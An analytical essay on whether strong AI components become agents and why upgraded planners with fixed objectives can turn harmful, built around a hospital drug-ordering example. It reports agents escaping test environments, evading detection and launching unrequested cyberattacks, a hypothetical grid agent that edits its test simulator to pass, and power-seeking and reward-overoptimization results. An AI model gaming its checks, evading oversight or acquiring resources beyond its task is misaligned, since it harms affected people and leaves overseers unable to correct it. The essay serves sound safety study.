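A tool might also give honest advice that leads its user to turn it into an agent. *Tools want to become agents* points out that the best plan makes the most effective use of everything the user controls, including the AI itself. If a hospital asks its planner how to keep the drug in stock, the accurate answer might be to let the planner place the orders. This resembles Veedrac's story of the text predictor that proposed a script, and in both cases a person has to agree to the proposal.

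### Whether agents outperform tools

Gwern's essay accepts that people could build tools and argues that they would lose to agents, for reasons of both economics and intelligence.

The economic argument is that human approval takes time. If a person's check takes up half the time a trading program needs for each decision, making everything else faster can at most double the program's speed. People may also stop adding anything useful. In chess tournaments for teams of humans and computers, the humans at first chose most of the moves, but from around 2007 human mistakes, including misclicks, increasingly decided the games.

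This works well for share trading and poorly for a hospital that orders once a week, where a ten-minute check makes almost no difference. Drexler similarly expects AI to take over decisions where speed is critical, such as guiding missiles. He expects people to keep strategic decisions, since a system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options to them.

Gwern's argument about intelligence, which is more relevant to parts, is that a system learns and computes better if it can choose what to compute and what to learn from. Neural networks already choose which parts of an input to concentrate on, and some choose how long to compute. Others select their own training examples or design other networks. Gwern treats all of these choices as actions and concludes that agency improves even pure prediction.

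For example, suppose a wholesaler rations any hospital that orders more than some number of vials between 1 and 1,000. A program that can choose the size of each test order will find the limit in about ten orders, because each one halves the remaining range. A program that learns from records of randomly sized orders would typically need more than a thousand records. Gwern cites a theoretical result of the same form, in which choosing the examples reduces the number needed to reach an error rate ε from roughly 1/ε to roughly log(1/ε).

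A short proof also shows that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool. An agent can always decline to act, which makes it a tool, so it does equally well where action is useless and better where action helps. Gwern notes that this assumes the agent has enough data to learn when not to act.

The weak point in Gwern's argument is that it uses "action" for very different things. Test orders reach a real wholesaler and use up vials that other hospitals may need. Concentrating on one part of an input, or training longer on difficult examples, changes only the computation. A world model could do both without selecting its forecasts for their effects on the drug supply, so most items on Gwern's list would make a part stronger without making it an agent in the sense that matters here.

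Only experiments in the outside world clearly cross that line, and good data from people can sometimes replace them. Gwern argues, probably rightly, that a tool could not learn to grip objects from random arm movements, because such data would contain no successful grips. V-JEPA 2's predictor instead learned from recordings of people controlling the arm, so people supplied the purposeful behaviour that random movements lack. People cannot provide such data when nobody can demonstrate the task. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, first learned to predict human moves, but it needed practice against itself to get from professional to superhuman strength.

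Open-ended work is even harder to do with tools. Someone might want an AI to found a company that makes the scarce drug and run it for years without supervision. The AI would face problems that no records cover, so it would have to try things, learn which ones fail and become less likely to try those again, which is reinforcement learning in a broad sense. If a reviewer had to approve every plan and every revision of the world model, the company would move far more slowly, and a competitor without reviewers would overtake it.

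This is a good argument that the assembled system must learn from results and act without waiting for approval, but it is less clear that any single part must. The system could learn by keeping a memory of past attempts, as the planners with frozen models described earlier do, and it could act through the scaffold. The proposer is again the difficult case. Much of an expert's skill is knowing which ideas are worth trying, and the obvious way to teach a proposer this is to reward it when its ideas work.

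### General ability from bounded services

Drexler's report describes how AI could become fully general without a general agent. Its premises are that people value AI for the tasks it performs, that no single task needs every ability, and that developing new abilities is a task AI can take over. AI systems would then improve AI technology the way research laboratories do, using many separate tools, with no system that rewrites itself. He calls the result comprehensive AI services.

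One of Drexler's examples, an AI system for engineering design, closely resembles the hospital's planner. One component turns a client's wishes into a specification. The core then generates, simulates and scores designs, and those that pass screening may be built. Drexler points out that none of the components has the task of optimising its own structure or the state of the world. He expects development to keep it that way, because abilities outside a component's task cost money and efficient design removes them.

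Drexler also rejects the assumption that a system of rational components must act as one agent. The usual argument relies on a theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern, which says that anything with consistent preferences acts as if it were maximising some function. Drexler replies that a component that performs one task and stops meets this condition almost trivially, since it has no chance to be inconsistent. There is also no standard way to add up these functions across several components, and people can set components to compete or to criticise each other's proposals. Fixed components cannot negotiate or adapt to one another's purposes, so they cannot easily collude.

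These arguments show that services need not add up to an agent, but in the hospital's planner they do. Its proposer, world model and search are all used to find plans that one scorer rates highly, and none of them criticises the objective. To get Drexler's protection, a developer would have to add components with a different job, such as predicting what people at other hospitals would object to.

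His expectation about efficiency also looks partly wrong now. In 2019 he wrote that an efficient translation system would never plan a vehicle's path, but developers have since found it convenient to use one LLM for translating, planning and writing code. A hospital that buys an LLM to suggest ordering plans therefore gets a part with many abilities beyond that task.

Drexler writes that there is no bright line between safe services and unsafe agents, and warns that coupled services might develop agent-like behaviour that nobody intended. He also thinks people will probably build general agents unless someone actively prevents it.

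### How goal-directed LLMs are

If strength brought agency with it, stronger LLMs should pursue the tasks they are given more fully. It is hard to test this, because a model that fails may lack either the ability or the drive. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two. They define goal-directedness as the tendency to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and measure it by

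GD = (R − R₀) / (R* − R₀),

where R is the model's average result on a task, R₀ the result of random choices, and R* the result the model would get if it made full use of its abilities. A model that does its limited best scores 1, and one that acts at random scores 0.

To estimate R*, Everitt and colleagues split each task into subtasks and tested the model on each separately. In one task, the model has to build the tallest possible tower from two of up to five simulated blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. It can measure a block as often as it likes, but every reading has a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. The researchers tested how accurately the model estimated the height of a single block, then simulated the towers it would build if it measured every block with that accuracy. In a made-up example, if random towers average 15 cm, the simulated towers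 17 cm and the towers the model actually built 16.4 cm, its score is (16.4 − 15)/(17 − 15) = 0.7.

The goal in the other tasks was two towers of equal height. In some versions, the model only had to name an arrangement. In others, it had to build the towers while a fifth of its actions went wrong at random and passages from Wikipedia interrupted the updates it received.

Eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic were tested in March and April 2025, and most fell short of full goal-directedness. They often took too few measurements when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full ability. Each model's score was fairly consistent across tasks, and motivational prompts helped only somewhat.

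This is modest evidence that more capable models are not always more goal-directed. It does not show that strong LLMs are non-agentic, because the study measured how fully a model pursues a task it is given, and a model could do that badly while still favouring some outcomes over others. The models tested are also old by now. The researchers had to leave out models that reason at length before acting, because these often invented the environment's replies, and much of the later progress has come from such models.

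MEG, the measure described earlier, rose sharply when the hospital replaced its proposer. Everitt and colleagues criticise MEG for confusing goal-directedness with capability. The old and new planners both score 1 on their measure, because each chose the best plan its parts could produce. By that measure, the upgrade changed what the planner could do but not how goal-directed it was.

#### The agents that misbehaved in 2026

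In the months before Bengio's September 2026 article, some AI agents broke out of test environments to cheat on assigned tasks, tried to avoid detection, and coordinated cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. Bengio hypothesizes that reinforcement learning is the main cause and that imitation contributes. On his account, a system rewarded for results during training searches, approximately, for the actions most likely to achieve them, and a larger model trained for longer searches better. In his view, staying in operation and gaining control help with almost any goal, so a system can pursue them even though no developer directly rewarded it for doing so.

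These agents were already goal-directed, because their developers had trained them to complete tasks and given them tools. The incidents are therefore evidence about what happens when such agents get stronger, but not evidence that a pure predictor would turn into an agent. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a web page that accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, claims more broadly that AIs tend to become more driven as developers train them to be more effective. That seems right for training that rewards effectiveness. The page also says that AI companies are trying to make their systems agentic because customers want it, which suggests that much of the trend is the companies' choice.

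Bengio agrees about the cause and thinks a different training method could avoid the problem. He founded LawZero to develop such a method, and the organisation argues that its predictor would stay non-agentic however capable it became.

### When an agent borrows the planner

Even if developers manage to build very strong forecasters and planners that are not agents, someone else may then build an agent that uses them. This is the "planning overhang" mentioned at the start. People who worried about AI agents used to expect early agents to plan poorly and improve slowly, which would leave time to learn from their mistakes. If excellent planning services already exist, a new agent could be dangerous as soon as it gets access to them, even if it can do little by itself.

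In the earlier calculation, replacing the proposer, checker and world model together raised a planner's chance of success from 0.04% to 74%. An agent that rents all three would get the same increase in a day. It needs only a goal and enough skill to ask good questions. For instance, a drug speculator's purchasing agent could query the forecasting service that the hospital uses and learn where the next shortage will do the most harm.

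One answer is that people can use the same planners as a dangerous agent. Drexler expects that societies with strong AI services would have excellent advice and security systems before they faced powerful agents, so a new agent would have no overwhelming advantage. This depends on defenders using the services and on defence being about as easy as attack. The benefit may also be uneven, because a planner about as good as a human expert adds little for people who can already hire the expert, but a lot for an agent that could not plan before. Both sides gain once planners are better than any expert.

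The overhang argument does not require any part to change, so it weakens the case for non-agentic parts as a safety measure even if they stay non-agentic. Their builder may be unable to control what someone else connects to them. A builder who controls access to the model can reduce this risk, for instance by refusing unknown customers or limiting how many plans customers can request, but publishing the model gives up that control.

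### Which question remains

If very strong parts have to be agents, the first premise is false for them and the argument about harmless parts no longer applies. The hospital is no safer in that case, and its safety depends on whether the rest of the planner can contain an agent introduced by an upgrade. The developer would at least know which part to examine, but examining it might be difficult. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that good behaviour becomes weaker evidence of good goals as systems become more capable, because a system with the wrong goals may behave well whenever that is useful to it.

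If strong parts need not be agents, we still have to ask whether upgrading them can make the planner dangerous. The hospital could install a proposer with no preference about the drug supply, and the search would still choose the regional buy-up. An inspector who checked the new proposer for bad goals would correctly find none.

The second case is more likely for world models, which can become much more accurate by training on recorded data. It also fits scorers that only apply a formula. The answer is open for proposers, since the strongest LLMs have all gone through some reinforcement learning and nobody has shown how good a proposer can get without it. A hospital that buys one of those LLMs today has to consider both cases. The search may select a harmful plan that the LLM listed without preferring it, and the LLM may have learned to word its plans so that pharmacists approve them.

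## What happens when the objective stays fixed and the planner gets stronger

Premise 4 is that an objective and checks good enough for a weak planner can fail for a stronger one, as the hospital's did after the LLM replaced its old proposer. They can fail in several ways, and a repair for one may not help with another.

### Values the objective leaves out

The hospital's staff presumably care about patients elsewhere, but those patients don't affect the score. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) study such omissions mathematically in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, people's true utility rises with each of several attributes of the world, but a robot's objective includes only some of them. Resources are limited, so increasing one attribute eventually means reducing another.

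For a hospital version, suppose a region receives 100 vials a week. The planner's objective is x, the number of vials its own hospital gets, and another hospital gets the rest. The true value of the division is √x + √(100 − x). The square roots reflect that each extra vial does less good, because a hospital treats its sickest patients first.

| Vials for this hospital (the score) | Vials for the others | True value |
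|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 13.4 |
| 50 | 50 | 14.1 |
| 80 | 20 | 13.4 |
| 100 | 0 | 10.0 |

If the hospital starts with 20 vials, a weak planner that raises its share to 50 does some good. A stronger planner with the same objective raises the share to 100 and leaves the region worse off than before. Someone who tested only the weak planner would see the score and the true value rise together.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the optimisation settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the objective ends at its lowest possible value. Their main theorem shows that a robot with an incomplete objective will eventually push true utility below any given level, however low, if two conditions hold. The missing attributes must be able to fall far enough, and moving the world far in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns, as in the table,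 are a typical reason the second condition holds. Without the second condition, the theorem fails for at least some incomplete objectives.

The hospital example only partly meets these conditions. Other hospitals cannot have fewer than zero vials, so the true value never falls below 10. And if the planner could persuade the manufacturer to produce more of the drug, its hospital could gain without anyone else losing. The theorem is also about a robot that optimises indefinitely, whereas a real planner stops when it runs out of options or compute, though an upgrade lets it go further before it stops.

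An objective can also go wrong by rewarding a step on the way to the real goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example in which reaching the goal earns a large reward M, but the system must then spend a very long time in an ordinary state. If the objective also gives a reward of M/20 for being at an intermediate stage, the best policy is to stay there and never reach the goal. Keeping a drug in stock is likewise only a means of treating patients. If the hospital connected its planner to the dispensing system, the surest way to keep the drug in stock would be to refuse it to patients.

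#### How much would a complete objective have to contain?

The obvious repair is to add the missing values. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, argue that this takes an impractical amount of information once a planner is capable enough. They consider objectives that rate outcomes and not the actions that lead to them, and a planner that knows exactly how the world works. To keep the expected true value above a safety threshold V, they prove, the objective must contain at least

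(1/p) · D(V ‖ v)

bits of information about what people want. Here v is roughly the true value that results when such a planner pursues an arbitrary objective, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two coins that land heads with probabilities V and v. The last quantity, p, is the chance that a capable planner could bring about a given outcome if it tried, averaged over the ways the world might work and taken for the most attainable outcome. An outcome is a detailed history of events, so p may be very small.

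With V = 0.5, v = 0.01 and p = one in a million, the bound is about 2.3 million bits, which means at least 2.3 million yes-or-no judgements. Collecting that many would be expensive but not impossible. Marklund and colleagues suggest far larger numbers. Describing one safe outcome might take terabytes, they say, and the objective would need to cover millions or billions of outcomes in case the first ones were unattainable. Nobody has measured v or p, so the theorem is better evidence of what the required number of bits depends on than of how large it is.

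The proof also assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. Marklund and colleagues relax this assumption by sorting outcomes into groups of equal value, and argue that the bound could stay just as large. But an enormous group of outcomes would satisfy an instruction such as "do not cause shortages elsewhere", and a capable planner could nearly always reach one of them. Some of these outcomes would still be terrible for reasons the instruction doesn't mention.

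Their result applies better to a modular planner than to an LLM on its own. They note that developers usually freeze a model after training, and that a frozen model does not explicitly maximise an objective while people use it. The hospital's search explicitly maximises one every time it compares plans.

### A scorer that is only roughly right

The hospital might try to capture all these values with a learned scorer. Pharmacists would compare pairs of plans, and a neural network would learn to predict which plan they prefer. It would probably learn to give lower scores to plans that cause regional shortages, at least when those plans resemble the ones in its training data, but it would also make mistakes.

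Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when a search relies on a scorer of this kind. Human judgements are expensive, so a large network that rates answers to prompts stood in for people. Smaller networks learned to imitate its preferences. A language model then wrote n answers to each prompt, a small network picked the best, and the researchers looked up the large network's rating of that answer. The average true gain over a single answer closely followed

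R = d(α − βd), with d = √KL and KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

As in the earlier calculation of steering power, KL measures how far the selection shifts the answers. The constant α reflects how much selection helps at first, and β how quickly it goes wrong. The gain is greatest at d = α/(2β) and disappears at d = α/β. With the illustrative values α = 1 and β = 0.25, the formula gives:

| Answers compared (n) | True gain |
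|---|---|
| 10 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 0.66 |
| 1 million | 0.38 |
| 24 million | 0 |

Gao and colleagues chose the formula using results for n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. The last two rows extrapolate well beyond 60,000, the final one by a factor of about 400, so nobody knows whether the gain would vanish there. The small networks' own scores kept rising after the true score had peaked, so a developer who saw only those scores would have had no sign that anything was wrong.

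Part of the gap between a plan's score and its true value appears even when the scorer's errors are unbiased. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in 2006. Suppose every ordering plan would really give 350 days in stock, and each forecast is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 4 days. The best forecast will average about 356 days among 10 plans, 360 among 100 and 363 among 1,000. The search picks the plan with the most overestimated result, which will still give only 350 days.

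This causes disappointment but not necessarily harm. If the true values and the errors are independent and normally distributed, plans with higher scores are still better on average, though by less than their scores suggest. When the two vary equally, a developer can correct for this by halving a plan's apparent advantage. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall after the peak mainly to hard selection finding answers unlike any the scorer learned from. If longer answers were always better in the training data, for example, the scorer may keep rewarding length after it stops helping.

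Not every upgrade made this worse. When the researchers replaced the language model that wrote the answers with one five times as large, the true score peaked at almost the same KL, and the gap between the two scores hardly changed. This counts against the simplest version of premise 4, that any stronger part makes a flawed scorer fail sooner. But the researchers compared only two sizes. They also warn that their models were too weak to manipulate a scorer deliberately, and that the formula may not hold for models that can.

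Training the scorer on more data helps, but slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) trained scorers on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and fitted the greatest true gain as a straight line in √log M, where M is the number of comparisons. This 500-fold increase in data raises √log M by only 40%. Removing the separate scorer does not solve the problem either. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall in methods that train a language model directly on people's preferences.

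The simplest remedy is to search less. In the table, a planner that stops at 147 candidates does better than one that compares a million. Marklund and colleagues prove a similar result in their own setting. Under a mild condition, even an objective with very little information about people's wishes can do some good if a penalty keeps the planner close to harmless default behaviour. Other limits on the search rest on the same idea, such as quantilizers, which choose at random among the better plans. Giving the search more compute without adjusting such a limit may undo its effect.

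### Plans that work only in the model

Even a perfect scorer can receive false predictions. Suppose the hospital has a cruder world model than before and a choice of three plans, again with invented figures:

| Plan | Crude forecast of days in stock | Actual days in stock | Days without the drug elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reorder at two weeks' stock | 350 | 350 | 44 |
| Cancel late orders and place them again | 362 | 310 | 40 |
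| Book the manufacturer's output months ahead | 345 | 365 | 900 |

In the hospital's records, new orders usually arrive sooner than orders that are already late. The crude model therefore predicts that cancelling a late order and placing it again will speed up delivery. The search picks this plan, but cancelling actually sends the hospital to the back of the queue, and the pharmacy has no drug on 55 days.

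An accurate world model fixes this mistake. But it also corrects the forecast for the third plan, which the crude model had underrated, so the search now picks that plan. The plan works as predicted, and other hospitals go without the drug for 900 days in total.

A better world model therefore helps when the score penalizes the consequences it newly predicts, and can do harm when the score ignores them. If the hospital subtracts a tenth of a point for each day the drug is unavailable elsewhere, the accurate model leads the search to earlier reordering, the best of the three options for the region. The hospital needs both the penalty and the accurate model, because with the crude model the search would still choose to cancel late orders.

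*Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes an AI agent that destroyed its own mail server to protect a secret given to it by someone other than its owner. According to the paper, the agent did not foresee that its owner would lose access too. A better world model would have predicted the loss, but the prediction would have stopped the agent only if it gave weight to its owner's access when choosing what to do.

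Developers can also make a search avoid plans for which the world model's predictions are uncertain. *Safety, Security, and Cognitive Risks in World Models* (Parmar, 2026) lists three such methods. MOPO subtracts a penalty for uncertainty from the predicted reward. MOReL divides situations into known and unknown, and penalises any plan that enters an unknown one. COMBO lowers its estimates of a plan's long-term value without calculating the uncertainty explicitly.

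Any of these might also have blocked the regional buy-up, since no past record contains one. But that protection would have been accidental, because the methods penalise uncertain predictions rather than harm. Once an upgraded world model has learned enough about large purchases to predict them confidently, the penalty shrinks and the planner can choose the buy-up. The upgrade has then removed a protection that nobody had listed.

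### When the world model's concepts change

A scorer written for one world model may not make sense in the model that replaces it. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) gives the example of an agent whose objective is to keep a region at a certain temperature, where temperature is defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent's new model is based on quantum physics and does not represent atoms as distinct objects, the agent can no longer calculate how well it is doing.

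The hospital could run into this problem during a routine software update. Its score uses xₜ, the stock on day t, which the old world model stored as one number. Suppose a new model tracks every vial separately, with its location, expiry date and the patient it is reserved for. The programmer then has to decide which vials count as stock. If they count every vial in the building, the unchanged formula no longer measures what the hospital had in mind, and the planner can score 365 days by keeping one expired vial on a shelf.

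One could try to translate objectives automatically. De Blanc's method looks for a mapping between the old and new models under which each simulates the other as closely as possible. In the test case, an agent whose objective is to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor believes the corridor has four cells, then learns that it has five. The best mapping the program found matched the right-hand ends with near certainty, so the objective carried over to the new model.

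The ends of the corridors were easy to match because the agent could see when it had reached one. The program matched the third (middle) cell of the new corridor to the second and third cells of the old one, with a probability of about one half each. If the objective had been to stand in the old third cell, the translated objective would have given full value to the new fourth cell and about half to the new third cell. The person who wrote the objective might not agree with those values.

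de Blanc presents the method as a starting point. It applies only to models with a finite number of states and takes too much computation for large ones. The paper also considers defining the objective by what the agent's sensors report, which would not change with the world model. For the hospital, this could mean a scale under the shelf. But the scale is only a proxy for usable medicine, and a planner could score well by putting anything heavy on it.

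### Why many objectives favour acquiring resources

The two most harmful plans so far, buying up the regional supply and booking the manufacturer's output, give the hospital control over something other people need. Alexander Turner and colleagues have tried to explain why such plans would do well under many objectives. Their *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) concerns systems that always choose optimally. Turner and Prasad Tadepalli extended the argument to a much wider class of systems in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022).

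Suppose, for example, that a planner has two possible first steps. If it leaves purchasing as it is, the year can end in only one way, a. If it first builds up a large reserve of money and medicine, it can then choose among three endings, b, c and d. There are 24 ways to rank the four endings, and a comes first in 6 of them. An optimal planner will therefore build the reserve under the other 18.

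A swapping argument gives the same ratio without counting all the rankings. We can exchange a with b, c or d in any ranking that has a at the top. Each exchange produces a different ranking under which the planner builds the reserve, so the planner builds it under three objectives for every one under which it does not.

The theorem requires the planner to be *retargetable*, but not optimal. Retargetable roughly means that swapping outcomes in the planner's objective can switch its choice from the smaller set of endings to the larger one. One of the paper's examples is a rule that receives a number from 1 to 6 and chooses option A only if the number is 1, so five of the six settings lead to option B. A rule that always chooses A is not retargetable, so the theorem does not apply to it.

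The hospital's old planner was close to that second rule. It would have produced some reorder level and quantity whatever objective the hospital wrote. The LLM's proposals cover many more outcomes, so a change in the objective can now lead to a very different plan. The theorem, which hardly applied to the old planner, is therefore relevant to the upgraded one.

The theorem is a poor basis for forecasts because it counts possible objectives, and developers do not choose objectives at random. Most of those it counts may be ones nobody would write. We don't need the count for the hospital, since we know the objective and can calculate that the buy-up scores best. The theorem is more useful as a warning that a quick change to the objective may not fix the problem. If the hospital scored its planner on patients treated or operations completed, a large reserve would probably still raise the score.

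Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), points out that being optimal does not by definition mean seeking power. It defines a state's power as the value an optimal system could obtain from it, averaged over objectives. In one example, one first step leads to a state with power 3/4 and another leads to a state with power 2/3, yet the second step is optimal twice as often.

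Real institutions also differ from these small models because other people respond to what the planner does. A hospital that hoards a scarce drug may face a regulator, a lawsuit or a wholesaler that stops selling to it. If so, the reserve leads to fewer possible endings, and the same argument favours leaving purchasing alone. Whether acquiring resources helps the planner therefore depends partly on its strength relative to those who might resist it, which upgrades change.

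### The dispute over LeCun's cost module

In LeCun's design, the intrinsic cost is a fixed scorer for a system he hopes will become very capable. Steven Byrnes, who works on giving such systems safe motivations, criticised the design in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023).

LeCun's suggested costs include equivalents of hunger, pain and curiosity. Byrnes argues that each would favour plans that give the system more control. For example, if a robot's cost rises as its battery runs down and people might not recharge it, a plan in which it secures its own power supply has a lower expected cost. Byrnes thinks removing these three terms would not be enough. The system may need curiosity to learn, and a useful objective such as designing a better solar cell would have the same effect.

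LeCun also suggests social terms, such as a low cost when nearby people are happy, but describes them in only a few phrases, so Byrnes guesses how a developer might build them. People would rate video frames from 1 to 10 on questions such as whether anyone nearby is in pain. A network would learn to predict a weighted average of the ratings, and the developer would freeze the trained network inside the cost module. A room full of people strapped to beds on heroin drips, thanking the machine, might get almost perfect marks. Byrnes sees no strong reason to expect the system to avoid every outcome like this, though he does not predict this particular one.

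Both the frozen network and the critic, which predicts future costs, must rate situations unlike their training examples. The search compares many plans and keeps those with the lowest predicted cost, including any that either network has wrongly rated as excellent. A commenter objects that the cost module probably reads the world model's internal representation rather than raw video. Byrnes replies that this might lessen the first difficulty but creates another, since the representation would keep changing as the system learned while the cost module stayed fixed. This is similar to the problem of changed concepts.

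LeCun does not seem to have answered the post in detail, but his public statements contain a general reply. He expects alignment to be manageable and easier than many people claim, and he considers the debate speculative until someone has a design for human-level AI. In an article he co-wrote, he argued that people confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate, and that intelligence does not produce this drive by itself. He compares AI safety to the safety of aircraft and cars, where engineers test a design, find its faults and add safeguards.

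The point about dominance is correct but incomplete, and it supports the first premise of the argument about planners. Byrnes derives the tendency towards control from a cost and a search that minimises it, and LeCun's system has both.

LeCun's engineering argument is harder to dismiss. His design is only a sketch, and developers would presumably test cost terms on weak systems for years before building strong ones. But success with a weak system may be poor evidence that a strong one will work if the search keeps getting better at finding cases the tests missed. Aircraft testing doesn't have this problem, because an aircraft doesn't search for those cases. Byrnes accepts that a solution probably exists, because humans have a roughly similar architecture and are sometimes kind, but he wants researchers to find it before they complete the rest of the design.

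*H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* (2023) proposes changing LeCun's architecture to meet these objections. One commenter on Byrnes's post suggests that the higher levels of the world model should change very slowly, perhaps hardly at all over five years, so that the critic, the tools for inspecting it and people's understanding can keep up. This would directly address the danger from upgrades, but a company whose competitors release a new model every few months would find it hard to accept.

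### What a catastrophe would require

A regional drug shortage could kill people, but it would not endanger a whole country. A bad objective can cause a catastrophe only if the planner also has enough reach and time, and nothing stops it.

A planner's reach is what its actions can affect. The hospital's planner controls one account and can buy one drug in one region, so even its worst plan has limited effects. A planner with the same faults could do far more damage if it allocated medicines for a continent.

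Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell extend their model so that a person can revise the objective or switch the robot off at regular intervals. Without further assumptions, the only safe choice is to switch it off at once, because it might do enormous harm before the first review. If the robot never wastes resources, the person can guarantee an improvement by including in the objective the attributes that currently matter most and revising the list as circumstances change. This works only if the robot changes the world slowly relative to how often the person reviews it, and if it does not obstruct the reviews.

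In the example with 100 vials, suppose the planner moves one vial a day to its own hospital and the staff review the division every week. They will step in before the hospital's share passes 57 vials, while the true value is still almost at its peak. If an upgrade lets the planner move 50 vials a day, its hospital will have all 100 by the end of the second day, and the same weekly review will come too late to prevent it.

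A stronger planner may also be harder to interrupt, even if keeping itself running is not one of its goals. The search can come to favour plans that will not alarm a manager who might freeze the hospital's account, just as it can come to favour plans that a pharmacist will approve.

Marklund and colleagues describe a case with all three ingredients. An AI agent maintains the software that runs an energy grid, and its objective depends on the number of power cuts and on whether its code passes regular tests in a simulator. Most cuts happen because a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold and equipment shuts down to protect itself. The agent loosens the thresholds, which reduces the number of cuts, and changes the simulator so that its code still passes. It has reach because it controls the grid, and it has time because loose thresholds may do no visible damage for months. The tests that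 should have led somebody to intervene no longer detect the danger. If the agent had been unable to edit the simulator, the operators would have had a chance to stop it, even with the same flawed objective.

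## Why separate safety proofs do not add up to a safe whole

The agent that maintained the energy grid was dangerous because it could both loosen the safety thresholds and edit the simulator. Premise 5 is about such combinations. According to it, a planner can still be dangerous even if each of its parts has been proved safe separately.

A property *composes* if every system built from parts that have the property also has it. For example, a device made of lead-free parts is itself lead-free. Costing under £100 does not compose, because two £60 parts cost £120 together, but a builder can still work out the total by adding the prices. Nobody has a similar general rule for working out whether a system is safe from what is known about its parts.

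### A theorem about combined capabilities

Cosimo Spera, who works at the software company Minerva CQ, gives a formal proof that safety does not compose in *Safety is Non-Compositional*. The proof uses a simple model of what a system can do:

- **Capabilities.** A system either has a capability or lacks it. V is the set of all capabilities under consideration.
- **Rules.** A rule (S, T) means that a system with every capability in S also gets those in T. A rule that needs several capabilities at once is called a *hyperedge*, and the capabilities and rules together form a *hypergraph*.
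- **Closure.** The closure cl(A) is everything that a system starting with the capabilities in A can reach. To calculate it, start with A, add the results of every rule whose requirements are met, and repeat until nothing new appears.
- **Safety.** Some capabilities are forbidden. A system is safe if its closure contains none of them.

Spera's main example is a travel assistant that starts with two capabilities, understanding a request and looking up the customer's profile. After five rounds of applying the rules, it has all twelve. The last, offering a discounted package, requires being able to book a flight, book a hotel and arrange insurance.

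The theorem is that two safe sets of capabilities can have an unsafe union. The proof needs only three capabilities, u₁, u₂ and f, and one rule, ({u₁, u₂}, {f}), where f is forbidden:

- cl({u₁}) = {u₁}, which is safe.
- cl({u₂}) = {u₂}, which is safe.
- cl({u₁, u₂}) = {u₁, u₂, f}, which is unsafe.

In the hospital's case, u₁ could be the ability to plan how to buy up the region's supply through orders that each stay under the cap, u₂ the ability to place and pay for orders, and f the ability to buy up the supply. An LLM that only writes text has u₁ but not u₂, and the hospital's old planner had u₂ but not u₁. Neither would show f if tested separately, but the upgrade put u₁ and u₂ in the same system.

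#### Why a diagram of pairwise links misses this

Many people would draw a planner's capabilities as a network of arrows, where an arrow from u to v means that having u is enough to get v. In such a network, combining two safe systems is always safe, because anything the combined system can reach lies at the end of a chain of arrows that starts from a single capability. One of the two systems already had that capability, so it could have reached the same end alone.

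Such arrows therefore cannot represent the three-capability example correctly. Drawing arrows from u₁ to f and from u₂ to f would make each system look dangerous by itself, while omitting them would make the combination look safe. Adding a special node that activates only when both u₁ and u₂ are present would restate the two-capability rule in another form.

Testing every pair of parts would reveal this danger, but it would miss a rule that needs three capabilities held by three different parts, because every single part and every pair would pass. A planner with five parts has 26 combinations of two or more parts, and one with twenty has over a million. A developer who knows all the rules can avoid testing these combinations by calculating the closure of the complete system once, which is quick. Listing every dangerous combination in advance can take far longer. If a forbidden capability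 has ten requirements, and either of two parts can meet each one, there are already 2¹⁰ = 1,024 smallest dangerous combinations.

### How much the theorem tells us about real systems

Spera calls the counterexample minimal and considers its simplicity a strength. Spera acknowledges that the phenomenon is familiar from logic and computer security, where researchers have studied for decades how users can combine harmless permissions to gain forbidden access. The paper's new contribution is to state it for AI systems assembled from tools and models.

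The theorem is correct, and a reader can check it by hand. Some of the paper's other results do not hold up as well. Spera claims that capabilities have diminishing returns, meaning that giving a system more capabilities never increases what the next one adds. The three-capability example contradicts this. Adding u₂ to a system with no capabilities gives it only u₂, but adding u₂ to a system that already has u₁ gives it both u₂ and f. The hospital's upgrades behaved similarly, since a better world model helped much more when the planner's other parts were already strong.

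Spera also claims that deciding whether a given set is a smallest dangerous combination is computationally very hard. This is mistaken, because one can remove each capability in turn and recalculate the closure, which the paper's own algorithm does quickly. Neither mistake affects the theorem about unions.

The model leaves out several features of real planners. It has no quantities, so the ability to place one small order is the same as the ability to place fifty. The hospital's cap failed because the planner could repeat small orders, and the model would show this only if someone added the total as a separate capability. In the model, adding a capability also never stops the system from doing something it could already do. Removing a capability from a safe system therefore always leaves it safe, whereas removing the order cap from a real planner could make it more dangerous.

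Even in a more realistic model, separate safety proofs would not add up to a safe whole, because the model would still have to allow for abilities that are harmful only in combination. The model's omissions matter more to anyone who wants to use it to certify a system, because the calculation finds only dangers that follow from the listed rules. The hospital's staff had never thought of the rule that linked the LLM's plans to a regional shortage.

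Spera goes too far in claiming that designing the parts better cannot fix the problem. If no part has u₁ and no rule produces it, the whole lacks it too. Stricter requirements on the parts can therefore sometimes hold for the whole, if the developer knows which requirements to impose.

### A spacecraft whose parts met their specifications

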